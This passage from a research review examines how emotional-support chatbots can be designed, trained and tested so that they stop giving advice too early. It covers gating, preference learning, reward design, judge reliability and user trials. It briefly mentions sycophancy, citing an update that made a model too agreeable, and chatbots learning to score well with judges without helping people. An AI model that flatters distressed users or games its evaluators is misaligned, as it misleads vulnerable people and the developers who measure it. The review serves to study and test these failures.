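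The study didn't test Llama 3.3 with a single ordinary prompt, so it can't show how much the stages helped. Participants complained that Aimi, which was built to hold back, paraphrased constantly and gave too little practical guidance. One said that it "repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me". Participants also wanted more practical guidance from the human coach, so the method may be partly responsible.

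Aimi's design would also need changes before it could support people in distress. When someone mentions job stress in a session about exercise, Aimi treats it as off-topic, acknowledges it briefly and steers the person back. That may suit a fitness coach, but it would be a serious mistake in an emotional support chatbot.

### A simple gate for suggestions

A developer who mainly wants to prevent premature advice may not need a full planner. A gate can block suggestions until certain conditions hold and leave most other choices to the model. The gate below is an untested illustration.

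The system begins by having a model read the conversation and fill in a short form. The form covers urgency, whether the person has asked for or refused advice, what they want, what they have tried, and any missing fact that would change the answer. For each entry, the model must quote the user's words or write "unknown". Ordinary program code then goes down this table and stops at the first row that applies:

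| What the form shows | What the reply may do |
|---|---|
| Possible harm, or a deadline within hours | State the most important step immediately |
| The person's latest word on advice was no | Acknowledge, reflect or ask, without suggestions |
| A request for advice or a yes to an offer, with no essential fact missing | Give advice |
| A request or a yes, with an essential fact missing | Ask for the fact once, then give a conditional answer |
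| No request, and the last two replies both asked questions | Reflect, or offer advice and wait |
| Anything else | Acknowledge, reflect or ask, without suggestions |

A second call to the model writes the reply within those limits. When the gate blocks suggestions, a third call checks the draft and requests one rewrite if it contains any. The check matters because models don't always follow the strategy they receive, as Kang et al. and Ye et al. both found.

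Suppose someone writes, "My flatmate hasn't paid rent for two months and I keep covering it. I'm such a pushover." The form records no deadline or request, so the gate blocks suggestions, and the chatbot might ask what has made it hard to refuse. The person answers, "He cries. I've asked him twice. Should I tell the landlord?" The person has now made a request, and the form records the two failed attempts, but the answer depends on the lease. The chatbot can ask, "Is his name on the lease as well as yours?" If the person doesn't know, it gives advice for both cases instead of asking again.

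The gate makes replies slower. Aimi, which also makes several calls to a model for each message, took a median of 4.8 seconds to respond, and 90% of its replies arrived within 6.5 seconds. That is probably acceptable in a text chat, where Aimi's human competitor took 38 seconds, but awkward in a voice call. A final check adds further delay because the app can't show the reply as the model writes it. Running the check only when the gate blocks suggestions avoids this delay for urgent messages, and using a smaller model to fill in the form could also save time.

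Mistakes in the form are a more serious problem. If the model misreads one message in 20, and the errors are independent, a ten-message conversation has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Missing a danger could delay help, and missing a request could leave someone with reflections they don't want. If the form leaves it unclear whether the person is in danger, the chatbot should ask about safety directly. If it is unclear whether "I don't know how to tell her" is a request, the chatbot can offer an idea and let the person accept or decline.

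Rules can also be too rigid for the way people talk. Aimi advances one stage at a time, so a person who arrives with a clear goal and wants help planning may have to wait. The gate avoids some of this by filling in the form again after every message, so it can open on the first reply or close again when the subject changes. It still doesn't allow for every good exception. A tired carer who asks for nothing might be grateful to hear straight away that a local charity offers free respite care, but this gate would make the chatbot ask first.

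## Training models to be more patient

Training changes a model's habits by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that some replies become more likely in every conversation. A gate or a strategy planner steers the model from outside and leaves those habits as they were. Training can draw on thousands of examples that would never fit in a prompt, and the resulting habit takes up no room in the conversation. But a trained habit is harder to undo than a line in a prompt, because the developer usually has to train the model again instead of deleting the line.

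Researchers have tried three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate replies by good supporters. In preference learning, it learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, receives a score for each one or for the conversation that follows, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

### Copying good supporters

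In supervised fine-tuning, a developer shows the model a conversation from a dataset such as ESConv up to each supporter message and trains it to produce the strategy and reply that the supporter chose. If the supporter asked a question, the model learns to ask one at that point, but it doesn't learn that a suggestion would have been worse.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* that this gap makes preference bias worse. They fine-tuned each of three small models twice, once by changing all the weights and once by training a small add-on (LoRA). Bias rose in three of the six cases and fell slightly in the others. The largest rise was in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.18 to 2.65. That is the highest possible score with eight strategies, but it doesn't mean that Llama always used a single strategy. A model can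 reach it with only a few errors if one strategy wins every disagreement it is involved in.

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning gave lower bias than a plain prompt in all four of their tests. They still describe fine-tuning as increasing bias, which is true only in comparison with some of their other prompting methods. The two studies used different prompts and amounts of data, so it isn't clear why their results disagree. Fine-tuning probably makes a model choose strategies more accurately, but a developer can't count on it to reduce the model's bias.

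### Learning from rejected replies

Zhao and colleagues' own method, chain-of-strategy optimisation, adds examples of what not to do. They began with 100 conversations from ExTES, a dataset of support dialogues written by ChatGPT, and explored other ways in which each could have gone. For this they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out promising moves and follows each one for a few steps to see where it leads:

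1. A language model scores each of eight strategies for the supporter's next message.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes a reply that uses a promising strategy, then plays the distressed person and answers it.
3. The conversation continues in this way for a few more turns.
4. A judge model scores the supporter's replies for empathy, information, naturalness and strategy, and the average counts towards the score of the move that led there.

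After many rounds, each move's score partly reflects what came after it. High-scoring replies became the preferred examples, and low-scoring alternatives at the same point in the conversation became the rejected ones. The search expanded the 100 conversations into 423, with 14,383 messages, including 8,157 rejected replies.

The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares each reply's probability under the model in training with its probability under the original model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and the comparison with the original discourages unnecessary changes to the model.

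The table shows the results with LoRA. Each cell gives the original model's score, then its score after ordinary fine-tuning, then its score after chain-of-strategy optimisation. Proficiency is again scored out of 100.

| Model | Proficiency | Preference bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8 → 31.3 → 34.5 | 1.18 → 2.65 → 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 → 21.5 → 23.2 | 2.47 → 2.45 → 2.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3 → 31.4 → 35.8 | 1.33 → 1.55 → 1.23 |

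The new method improved modestly on the original models, except when the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights, which raised its bias to 1.54. Human raters found the new method's replies more satisfying than the fine-tuned model's in 62% of comparisons and less satisfying in 19%.

The raters also checked 100 of the training pairs. They thought the preferred reply had the better strategy in 61% of the pairs and the worse one in 15%. They found it more empathetic in 46% and less empathetic in 33%, so in a third of the pairs the training taught the model to avoid the reply that sounded more empathetic. That may be fine, since a warm reply can still use the wrong strategy, but a developer who picks pairs by warmth alone would train a different model.

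A developer could write pairs aimed specifically at premature advice. Here are three untested examples:

| The person's message | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I lost my job last week and I haven't told my family." | "What are you afraid would happen if they knew?" | "Tell them tonight, then update your CV." |
| "So that's the whole story. How do I word it to my wife?" | "You could say, 'I lost my job last week and I was ashamed to tell you.'" | "What makes it hard to find the words?" |
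| "He blocked the door so I couldn't leave. Am I overreacting?" | "No. That's dangerous. Are you safe right now?" | "That sounds upsetting. How did it make you feel?" |

If every rejected reply contained advice, the model could learn that advice is always wrong. The training set may not need to be huge, because Zhao and colleagues' method began to outperform ordinary fine-tuning at 200 to 300 dialogues, though each dialogue supplied many pairs.

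### Rewarding consistent choices and exploration

Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) use reinforcement learning with a goal for each case that depends on how well the model already handles it. They first fine-tune the model on the whole dataset. Then, for each point in a conversation, they sample ten replies, each with a different example in the prompt, and count how many use the same strategy as the human supporter.

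If all ten match, they call the case "highly known". If none match, it is "unknown". Anything in between is "weakly known". The reward has two parts. One is accuracy, the share of samples with the correct strategy. The other depends on entropy, a measure of how spread out the ten choices are:

`entropy = −Σ p × log p`

Here p is the share of samples that use a given strategy, and the logarithm is natural. If all ten samples agree, entropy is zero. With eight strategies it can't exceed log 8, about 2.08, so dividing by log 8 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For highly and weakly known cases, the model earns more when its choices agree:

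`reward = accuracy + (1 − entropy / log 8)`

For unknown cases it earns more when they vary, because a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer will never stumble on the right one:

`reward = accuracy + entropy / log 8`

Suppose the person who lost a job has just written their first message, and the human supporter replied with a question. Eight of the model's ten samples choose "question" and two choose "suggestion", so accuracy is 0.8. Entropy is −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2), or 0.50, and dividing by 2.08 gives 0.24. The second part of the reward is 1 − 0.24, or 0.76, and the total is about 1.56. The researchers then subtract a small penalty if the model has drifted from the version they started with.

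The next table gives the reward for other possible sets of samples, before that penalty.

| Strategies in the ten samples | Accuracy | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 question | 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 8 question, 2 suggestion | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| 1 question, 9 suggestion | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 1 question, 3 suggestion, 3 reassurance, 3 information | 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.47 |
| 5 suggestion, 5 reassurance | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
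| 10 suggestion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second part of the reward favours agreement among a model's answers, whether or not the answer they agree on is right. A model that gives nine suggestions and one question therefore receives twice the reward of one that asks a single question and divides the rest among three strategies, although both were right once. The reward for accuracy still pushes against this, but a model that already gives mostly suggestions has little incentive to vary its answers once it has been right a single time.

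The paper also doesn't explain how it turns a shared score into a separate score for each reply. The training algorithm, GRPO, learns from differences between replies to the same message, but the published formula gives one accuracy and one entropy for all ten samples.

The method nevertheless did well on ESConv:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: proficiency | Qwen2.5 7B: bias | Llama 3.1 8B: proficiency | Llama 3.1 8B: bias |
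|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.1 | 2.22 | 7.6 | 2.34 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 12.4 | 1.19 | 12.6 | 0.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.1 | 1.79 | 21.8 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with an ordinary reward | 26.3 | 1.73 | 22.7 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuning, then the two-part reward | 26.2 | 1.12 | 24.3 | 1.03 |

Most of the gain in proficiency came from fine-tuning. The two-part reward mainly reduced bias, though putting two examples in Llama's prompt reduced its bias more. On ExTES, the two-part reward improved proficiency over the ordinary reward by 1.6 points for Qwen and 3.0 for Llama, but bias barely changed (0.64 against 0.65 for Qwen, and 0.73 against 0.75 for Llama). Three annotators compared replies for 50 samples from ESConv and found those from the two-part reward more satisfying in 41% of cases and those from the ordinary reward more satisfying in 25%.

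Zhou and colleagues also propose that the bias begins in pretraining, a model's first round of training, and doesn't come only from unbalanced fine-tuning data. They suggest that a model favours familiar strategies because it has learned little about when to use the others. Their experiments can't establish this, because both models had already been through instruction tuning and the researchers didn't test earlier versions. Fine-tuning only on weakly known cases reduced bias and somewhat lowered proficiency, but it could have reduced bias wherever the bias came from.

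Their own table also gives reason for doubt, because adding two examples to the prompt cut Llama's bias from 2.34 to 0.81 without changing what the model had learned. A good part of the bias seems to depend on how the researchers worded the task. The label "unknown" means only that the model never matched one supporter's choice, so it can cover good habits.

### Credit for an early question

If someone feels better after eight messages, a training method needs a way to identify which of the earlier replies helped. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFlow, a system designed to address this problem.

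Like Zhao and colleagues, they build a tree of possible conversations in which language models play the distressed person, the supporter and the judge. The judge gives a low strategy score to moves that come too early for the stage of the conversation. Each move also receives credit for what happens over the next few turns.

The researchers then treat this value as a flow, like water through branching pipes. In the exact version of the theory, the flow at any point in a conversation equals the total reward of all the endings reachable from that point. The model should choose each strategy in proportion to the flow down its branch.

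In the invented example about one-turn scoring, a plan scored 8 at first and 22 over four replies, while a question scored 5 at first and 28 over four replies. A model that chose between them in proportion to their first scores would ask the question 5 times in 13, or 38% of the time. If it chose in proportion to the totals, it would ask the question 28 times in 50, or 56% of the time. Counting the later turns makes the question the more likely opening, but the model would still begin with a plan 44% of the time. Choosing in proportion keeps replies varied, as Zou and colleagues want, but it also keeps much of the premature advice.

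Before each reply to a user, AFlow simulates several ways the conversation could continue, then makes the first move of the best one. This adds 12 model calls per turn to those needed for an ordinary reply.

The training also compares flow and probability over every unbroken stretch of a conversation, not just the whole conversation. A path with eight supporter moves has 36 such stretches, so the model gets many signals about the value of an early question instead of one at the end. Without this part, AFlow's macro-F1 for strategies on ESConv fell from 63.6 to 55.1.

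Zou and colleagues started from 1,000 ExTES conversations and 500 from ESConv, and mainly trained Qwen2.5 7B. On ESConv, AFlow matched the reference strategy 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.2% for Claude 3.5 and 58.4% for GPT-4o. But the researchers had expanded the test conversations with the same kind of search that produced the training data, which may have given AFlow an advantage. The paper also gives the size of the training set as 15,000 conversation paths in one place and 1,000 in another.

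Human judgements are more persuasive. Five annotators with a background in counselling compared AFlow's replies with GPT-4o's in 100 conversations. Overall, they preferred AFlow's 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 16.3% of the time, and called the rest ties.

The study's plan called for annotators to compare whole conversations on "advice timing", meaning whether suggestions came after enough understanding and support. The paper reports no scores for this, so the only evidence on timing is a few chosen examples. In one, someone who hates fighting is angry with a roommate who leaves the kitchen in a mess. AFlow reflects the person's frustration, then their wish for peace at home. It offers to work out some wording together only after the person says that maybe they need to speak up. The comparison system suggests options in its first two replies. The example shows the behaviour a developer would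 want, but not how often AFlow achieves it.

### Changing what counts as a good reply

All of these methods reward replies by the same standards from the first message to the last. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) think the standards should change as the conversation does. Somebody may need comfort at first, then help to understand what happened, and later a plan.

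CARE trains a separate model to write a new marking scheme for every turn. The scheme divides the marks among understanding the person's situation, responding to their feelings, and helping them move forward, and lists specific criteria under each. A judge model then marks the chatbot's candidate replies against the scheme.

In one of the paper's cases, a user has a leaking pipe, a brother who won't help and a family that is suffering for it. The scoring scheme gives 45% of the marks to moving forward, 30% to understanding and 25% to feelings. The reply averages 3.5 out of 5 on the first two and 2.5 on feelings, for a total of 3.25. In another case, a parent blames themselves for a son's withdrawal, and the scheme gives 45% to feelings and 25% to moving forward. Those weights would have lowered the pipe reply's score by only 0.2, to 3.05. The two situations are very different, so much of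 the scheme's adaptation to each case must come from the criteria.

The researchers' tests support this. On SentientBench, a set of conversations with simulated users, the full method scored 91.4. The score fell to 64.2 with equal weights and to 41.6 with a fixed list of criteria.

Huang and colleagues trained the scheme writer, a version of Qwen3 8B, on 1,500 examples based on existing conversations, then on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. The second step made it more patient. It gave the most weight to feelings early on and switched to understanding at about the eighth turn on average. But the chatbot's training conversations were only eight turns long, so it had little practice with the later priorities.

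Huang and colleagues added CARE to RLVER and MICA, two existing methods that train a chatbot in conversations with simulated users. All versions used Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows overall scores from three judge models on EMPA, a test that follows a simulated person's progress through a whole conversation.

| Judge | RLVER | MICA | RLVER with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
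| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

Every judge model scored CARE highest, but their scores for it varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated it near perfect, while GPT-5.5 gave it less than half that score. A smaller DeepSeek model had supplied the scores used in training, which might have raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred CARE, though less strongly. When they had a preference, they chose its reply 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for RLVER's and 23.9% for MICA's.

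CARE also changed how much the chatbots advised. It moved RLVER away from advice and paraphrasing and towards reappraisal. MICA, which had mostly paraphrased, began to ask more questions and give more information. But a chatbot that gives less advice isn't necessarily more patient. Suggesting another way to see a divorce can be as premature as telling someone to hire a lawyer, and the study didn't measure when the chatbots offered reappraisals or advice.

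The CARE versions may be less warm. On another test, EQBench3, all three judges gave them lower warmth scores than MICA, even though their overall scores were higher. This could be an improvement for a chatbot that gushes. Training for more warmth has risks too, since it can reduce a model's accuracy.

### What companies say they aim for

Chatbot companies have published a fair amount about how their models should handle feelings and personal decisions, but much less about whether the models follow this guidance.

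OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that if a user asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help the person think by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI also admits that an update earlier in 2025 made the model too agreeable, and says it has changed how it uses feedback to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked a reply in the moment. Relying on immediate reactions is the same fault that researchers see in one-turn rewards. The post gives no figures for either change.

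Later entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes with competing aims. In October 2025, the company revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to include examples of acknowledging a distressed person's feelings without reinforcing harmful beliefs. A February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant was meant to put the most important information first when users ask for advice. Another, in May 2026, was supposed to give GPT-5.5 Instant better pacing in practical help and fewer long or bullet-heavy replies. Each change may be sensible for the messages it was designed for. But a model that treats a sad story as a request for advice will follow the February aim by opening with its best suggestion.

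OpenAI has published results for a narrower set of problems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company found that more replies followed its rules after a 2025 update on sensitive conversations. The share rose from 27% to 92% for signs of psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies. These large gains suggest that a developer can change how a widely used model responds to distress. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT can be a supportive space for people to process their feelings, but it doesn't list the timing of advice among the areas this work covers.

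Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 5 is also evidence of an aim, but it is an instruction, so it doesn't show what Anthropic trains the model to do.

OpenAI's example about the boyfriend is debatable even as an aim. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal from outside the companies, also calls for a model to ask clarifying questions before it advises. But if the person asks for a recommendation and the model has enough information, it should give one. This seems better, because a woman whose boyfriend has blocked the door needs a plain answer rather than a list of pros and cons.

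### Weaknesses these methods share

The reference answers are unreliable because they come from crowdworkers in ESConv and from ChatGPT in ExTES. A model that matched them perfectly would only be about as good at timing as those supporters.

Simulated people are a bigger problem, because their instructions can determine which habits succeed. Zhao and colleagues told their simulated person not to reveal everything at first and to clarify only when asked. Zou and colleagues' simulated person could add at most one new detail per message. Asking questions is bound to look useful when the simulated person is withholding information. Real people vary much more. Some explain everything in their first message and would find a model trained to ask questions tiresome. The simulated supporters also had to keep most replies under about 25 words, which left little room for a list, so some of the restraint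 in the training data comes from the word limit.

The same kind of model often supplies both the training reward and the final score, so a chatbot can learn to score well without getting better at helping anyone. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge: one chatbot received 95.8 from one judge and 38.4 from another. The human evaluations avoid the problem of shared models, but they compared replies or short conversations, and none followed a distressed person who used the trained chatbot about a problem of their own.

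Finally, almost all of the trained models had between seven and nine billion weights, far fewer than the strongest chatbots are thought to have. Huang and colleagues tried CARE on larger versions of Qwen3 and tested them on EQBench3. CARE raised the overall score by 6.6 points for the 8B model, 5.1 for the 14B and 2.9 for the 32B, and the gain for the 32B is not much larger than the variation between runs. Bigger models start from a higher score and may have less to learn from this training, or they may need better examples. Three models from one family are too few to tell which, but the results give developers little reason to expect a large model to gain as much as a small one.

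## Testing whether the change helped and what it cost

A fair test measures whether changing the prompt, adding a planner or retraining the model has reduced premature advice. It also measures how often the model fails people who plainly asked for advice, and checks for side effects such as agreeing with whatever an upset person says.

### A test with matched openings

The tester first collects about 200 opening messages in which someone describes a painful situation without asking for anything. For each message, the tester writes a card listing what happened, what the person wants, what they have tried, and one key fact that would change the advice. For the person who lost a job, the key fact might be that their father-in-law had arranged the job. A volunteer or a language model then uses the card to play the person in two conversations of about six turns each, first with the old version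 of the chatbot and then with the new one.

Using the same cards for both versions matters because a new version that happened to get the easier people would look better than it is. When Fonseca and colleagues tested four models on simulated dementia caregivers, the caregiver's identity accounted for 45 to 56% of the variation in emotional change, more than the choice of model did.

The cards should also differ in how forthcoming the person is, so that the test doesn't automatically favour replies that ask questions. On half the cards, the person could volunteer the key fact in their second message.

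Coders then read the conversations in random order, without knowing which version wrote the replies. They record four things:

| What the coder records | How to decide |
|---|---|
| Turn of the first suggestion | Count gentle ones too, such as "some people find it helps to write things down" |
| Turn of the first request for advice | Count a yes to an offer as a request |
| Turn at which the key fact comes out | Write "never" if it doesn't |
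| Words written by each side | Let a program count them |

Advice is early if it comes before the user has either given the key fact or asked for advice. An offer such as "I have an idea, would you like it?" doesn't count as advice, and an urgent safety step doesn't count as early. If the chatbot makes no suggestion in six turns, the coder writes "none by turn six". The tester should compare the share of conversations with early advice rather than the average turn when advice first appears, because calculating that average would require leaving out conversations without a suggestion or making up a number for them.

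Two coders should code the same first 50 conversations and settle their disagreements before dividing up the rest. Blinding will be imperfect because a coder may guess that the short replies came from the new version, but it still helps with borderline cases.

The word counts give the talk-to-listen ratio. A lower ratio usually means that the chatbot lets the person talk more, but the ratio also falls when a person has to explain the same thing three times because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding. The tester should therefore report both word counts and the ratio.

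Finally, the test needs a control set of about 100 messages that plainly ask for advice and include everything needed to give it, such as "How do I word this email?" with the facts attached. The model should answer these in its first reply. Without them, the test would have the same gap as Qi's study of minimal responses, which covered only moments when a brief reply was suitable.

### Reading the results

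Suppose the old version advises early in 80 of 200 conversations and the new one in 44. The matched openings show what happened to each case:

| | New version advises early | New version doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version advises early | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Old version doesn't | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The change fixed 48 conversations and broke 12 that had been fine. The other 140 came out the same both times, so they don't help in deciding which version is better. If the change had made no real difference, the 60 conversations that did come out differently should have split roughly 30 to 30, since a model's replies vary from one run to the next. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

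`(48 − 12)² / (48 + 12) = 1,296 / 60 = 21.6`

Early advice fell from 40% of conversations to 22%, and the true drop is probably between 11 and 25 percentage points. If the change had no effect, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and would reach 21.6 about three times in a million. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, at least for messages like these.

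Suppose that on the 100 plain requests, failures to advise rose from 2 to 15. That rise is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the statistic would be 9.9 even if the new version fixed both of the old failures and added 15 others.

The tester should conclude that the change works but isn't ready to release. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many users begin with a plain request. If an early suggestion and a withheld answer are equally bad, the new version does more harm than the old one when more than 58% of conversations begin that way. If withholding an answer is twice as bad as advising early, that threshold falls to 41%. In Goel and colleagues' collection of posts by dementia caregivers, about 78% sought information. If those count as plain requests, the new version would raise mistakes from about 10 to 17 per 100 conversations.

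The next step is to read the 15 failures. If the model answered "How do I word this?" with "What makes it hard to find the words?", the prompt probably needs a plainer instruction to answer requests. The 12 newly broken conversations are also worth reading, since they may share a topic. The tester should then run the revised prompt on new messages, because a prompt adjusted to the first 300 may do well only on those. For any product where more than a fifth of users plainly ask for advice, a version with 50 early cases and 3 failures would be better than one with 44 early cases and 15 failures.

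It is best to choose the acceptable number of failures before seeing the results, because a developer who has spent a month on the new version may be too willing to accept 15 failures afterwards.

### Why LLM judges can mislead

Coding several hundred conversations by hand is slow, and a language model could do it in minutes. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning against relying on one. It collected four answers to each of 100 questions from a public forum where therapists answer strangers: the top-voted therapist's answer and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One hundred mental health professionals then rated the answers without knowing their source. Five professionals rated each answer, for a total of 2,000 evaluations, and the raters agreed well with one another.

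| Source of the answer | Overall, out of 5 | Empathy, out of 5 | Specificity, out of 5 | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 17% |

"Medical advice" here means guidance that only a licensed professional should give, such as recommending a drug or a therapy technique. Llama 3.3 had the highest ratings of the three models but also the most flags for medical advice, so a model can score well overall and still give advice it shouldn't. The most common fault among Llama's few low-rated answers was generalising or making assumptions without enough context, which is similar to giving advice too early.

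When Li and colleagues had language models score the same answers on the same criteria, most of the models gave higher scores than the professionals had. All of them gave every source the lowest possible score for harmful language, even where professionals had objected to some of the language. Most also missed every sentence that at least two professionals had marked as harmful or incorrect. Such a judge would be little use for comparing two versions of a chatbot, since it would give both high marks.

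The researchers also report that most of the judges, with GPT-5 as the exception, ranked the models differently from the professionals. Their main example, that the judges placed Gemini above GPT-4, is weak because the professionals scored those two only 0.02 points apart.

LLM judges do better with narrow questions. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) had two newer models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rate whether and how strongly each of nine specific behaviours appeared in a reply. Their scores agreed fairly well with the average of two clinically trained raters (0.63 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But this check covered only 60 replies, and narrow questions don't always make a judge reliable. In another part of *CounselBench*, GPT-4.1 answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults, and a professional who checked 96 of its answers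 agreed with 73%.

"Does this reply contain a suggestion the person didn't ask for? If so, quote it" is a better question for this test than "How supportive is this reply?" because a human can check the quotation. The tester should compare the judge's answers with those of human coders on at least 50 conversations from each version.

Checking both versions separately matters because the judge's errors may differ between them. Suppose the judge catches 80% of early advice and wrongly flags 10% of the other conversations in both versions. In the worked example, it would report a fall from 76 cases to about 51, which understates the improvement but gets its direction right. But if the new version only changes "tell her" to "you might consider telling her", and the judge misses the softer wording, the results will show an improvement that never happened.

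The criteria can also be one-sided. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to users with delusions or in distress, gives an empathy judge seven criteria, including "Avoiding Unsolicited Advice", "Listening vs. Fixing" and "Validating Before Problem-Solving". These suit the first half of the test well. But a reply could meet all seven without explaining how to word an email, so the control set needs a separate check of whether the person got an answer.

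### Following a person's mood over time

Counting advice shows what the model did but not how the person fared. Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, propose measuring a user's mood after every turn and scoring its whole course. Their simplest measure, the baseline emotional level, is the average:

`BEL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T`

Here s₁ is the person's mood after the first turn, and T is the number of turns. Suppose one person's mood over six turns goes 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and another's goes 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20. Both average 45, though the first person's mood improves and the second's worsens.

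Two further measures distinguish these people. Emotional trajectory volatility compares how often mood rises from one level to another with how often it falls back down. Bigger moves count for more, as do rises from a very low mood. Despite the name, a higher score is better. The score would be positive for the first person and negative for the second. Emotional centroid position compares the average mood before each step with the average after it. These averages are 40 and 50 for the first person, and 50 and 40 for the second.

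The researchers ran 18 models through conversations of 40 extra turns in 118 situations. Some conversations introduced bad news partway through. For example, someone who regrets their own choices faced a family gathering full of successful relatives. This is useful for testing patience, because a chatbot that has listened well for ten turns may go back to lists when the person has a setback. In English, average mood ranged from 33.9 with Mistral 3.2 to 49.0 with Kimi K2, and ChatGPT-4o came second at 48.9.

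However, GPT-4o played all the users, and another model estimated their mood from their messages. In a separate check that used only positive and negative labels, the model's estimates matched human labels for about 90% of English messages and 75% of Chinese ones. Fonseca and colleagues warn that a simulated person's improvement may just be one model echoing another's language. A chatbot that writes cheerfully could get cheerful replies even if it doesn't help people.

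Mood can also be the wrong target. In Tan and colleagues' results, turning the person's attention to something else raised mood faster than any other strategy. Changing the subject is sometimes kind, but a chatbot that did it whenever someone mentioned their shame would score well without learning what they were ashamed of. Someone who finally says what they are afraid of may feel worse for a few minutes, so a score that falls with their mood would favour a quick pep talk.

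Mood scores are therefore most useful as a warning. If the new version's users end with lower scores than the old version's, or don't recover after bad news, someone should read those conversations. It makes more sense to ask real users directly, at the end of the conversation and again some weeks later, whether they felt understood, whether they got what they came for, and what they did next.

### What happens to people who get advice

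The largest trial considered here shows why the later questions matter. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Each person talked to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the prompt stressed safety, whether it asked for actionable or general advice, and whether the model received personal information about the participant. A ninth group talked about hobbies and interests for comparison.

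Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

Personal advice didn't benefit participants' well-being, which the researchers measured by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, the change in that score was slightly worse for the personal-advice groups than for the hobby group, and by the follow-up there was no reliable difference. People who had followed the personal advice reported greater improvement than those who hadn't, but so did people who had followed advice about a hobby. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to begin with.

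The hobby chatbot also gave advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, so the trial compared two conversation topics and doesn't show that listening would have worked better. Asking the model for actionable rather than general advice made no reliable difference to well-being or to whether people followed the advice, but it barely changed how much advice the model gave. Most participants were not in crisis, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

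The trial does make early advice look more consequential. About three quarters of people followed the chatbot's advice, so someone told to "tell your family tonight" may do it even if it doesn't suit their situation. When the model had personal details about them, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their well-being at follow-up was slightly better. The model got those details from a questionnaire and not by asking questions, so this is only indirect support for exploring a person's situation before giving advice.

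Other trials come closer to testing listening but don't test it directly. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih with more than 1,200 participants. People who talked to a chatbot that validated their feelings reported less anger than those whose chatbot didn't acknowledge emotion. This supports acknowledging feelings, but it doesn't show when to give advice.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared empathetic and non-empathetic versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. In the pilot study, participants found the non-empathetic version more enjoyable and satisfying, which surprised the researchers. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every message and wrote longer replies, which may have made it sound less natural. People who want an exercise plan may also need little sympathy.

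In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people to either a single session with a relationship chatbot or a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. They report improvements on 13 of 14 outcomes, including relationship satisfaction. But a comparison with writing can't separate the effect of the chatbot's listening from that of its suggestions.

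A direct trial would use one model, keep its acknowledgements the same, and vary only when it gives advice. One group would get advice in the first reply, another after a few questions, and a third only on request. Weeks later, the researchers would ask people what they had done and whether they regretted it.

### When listening turns into agreement

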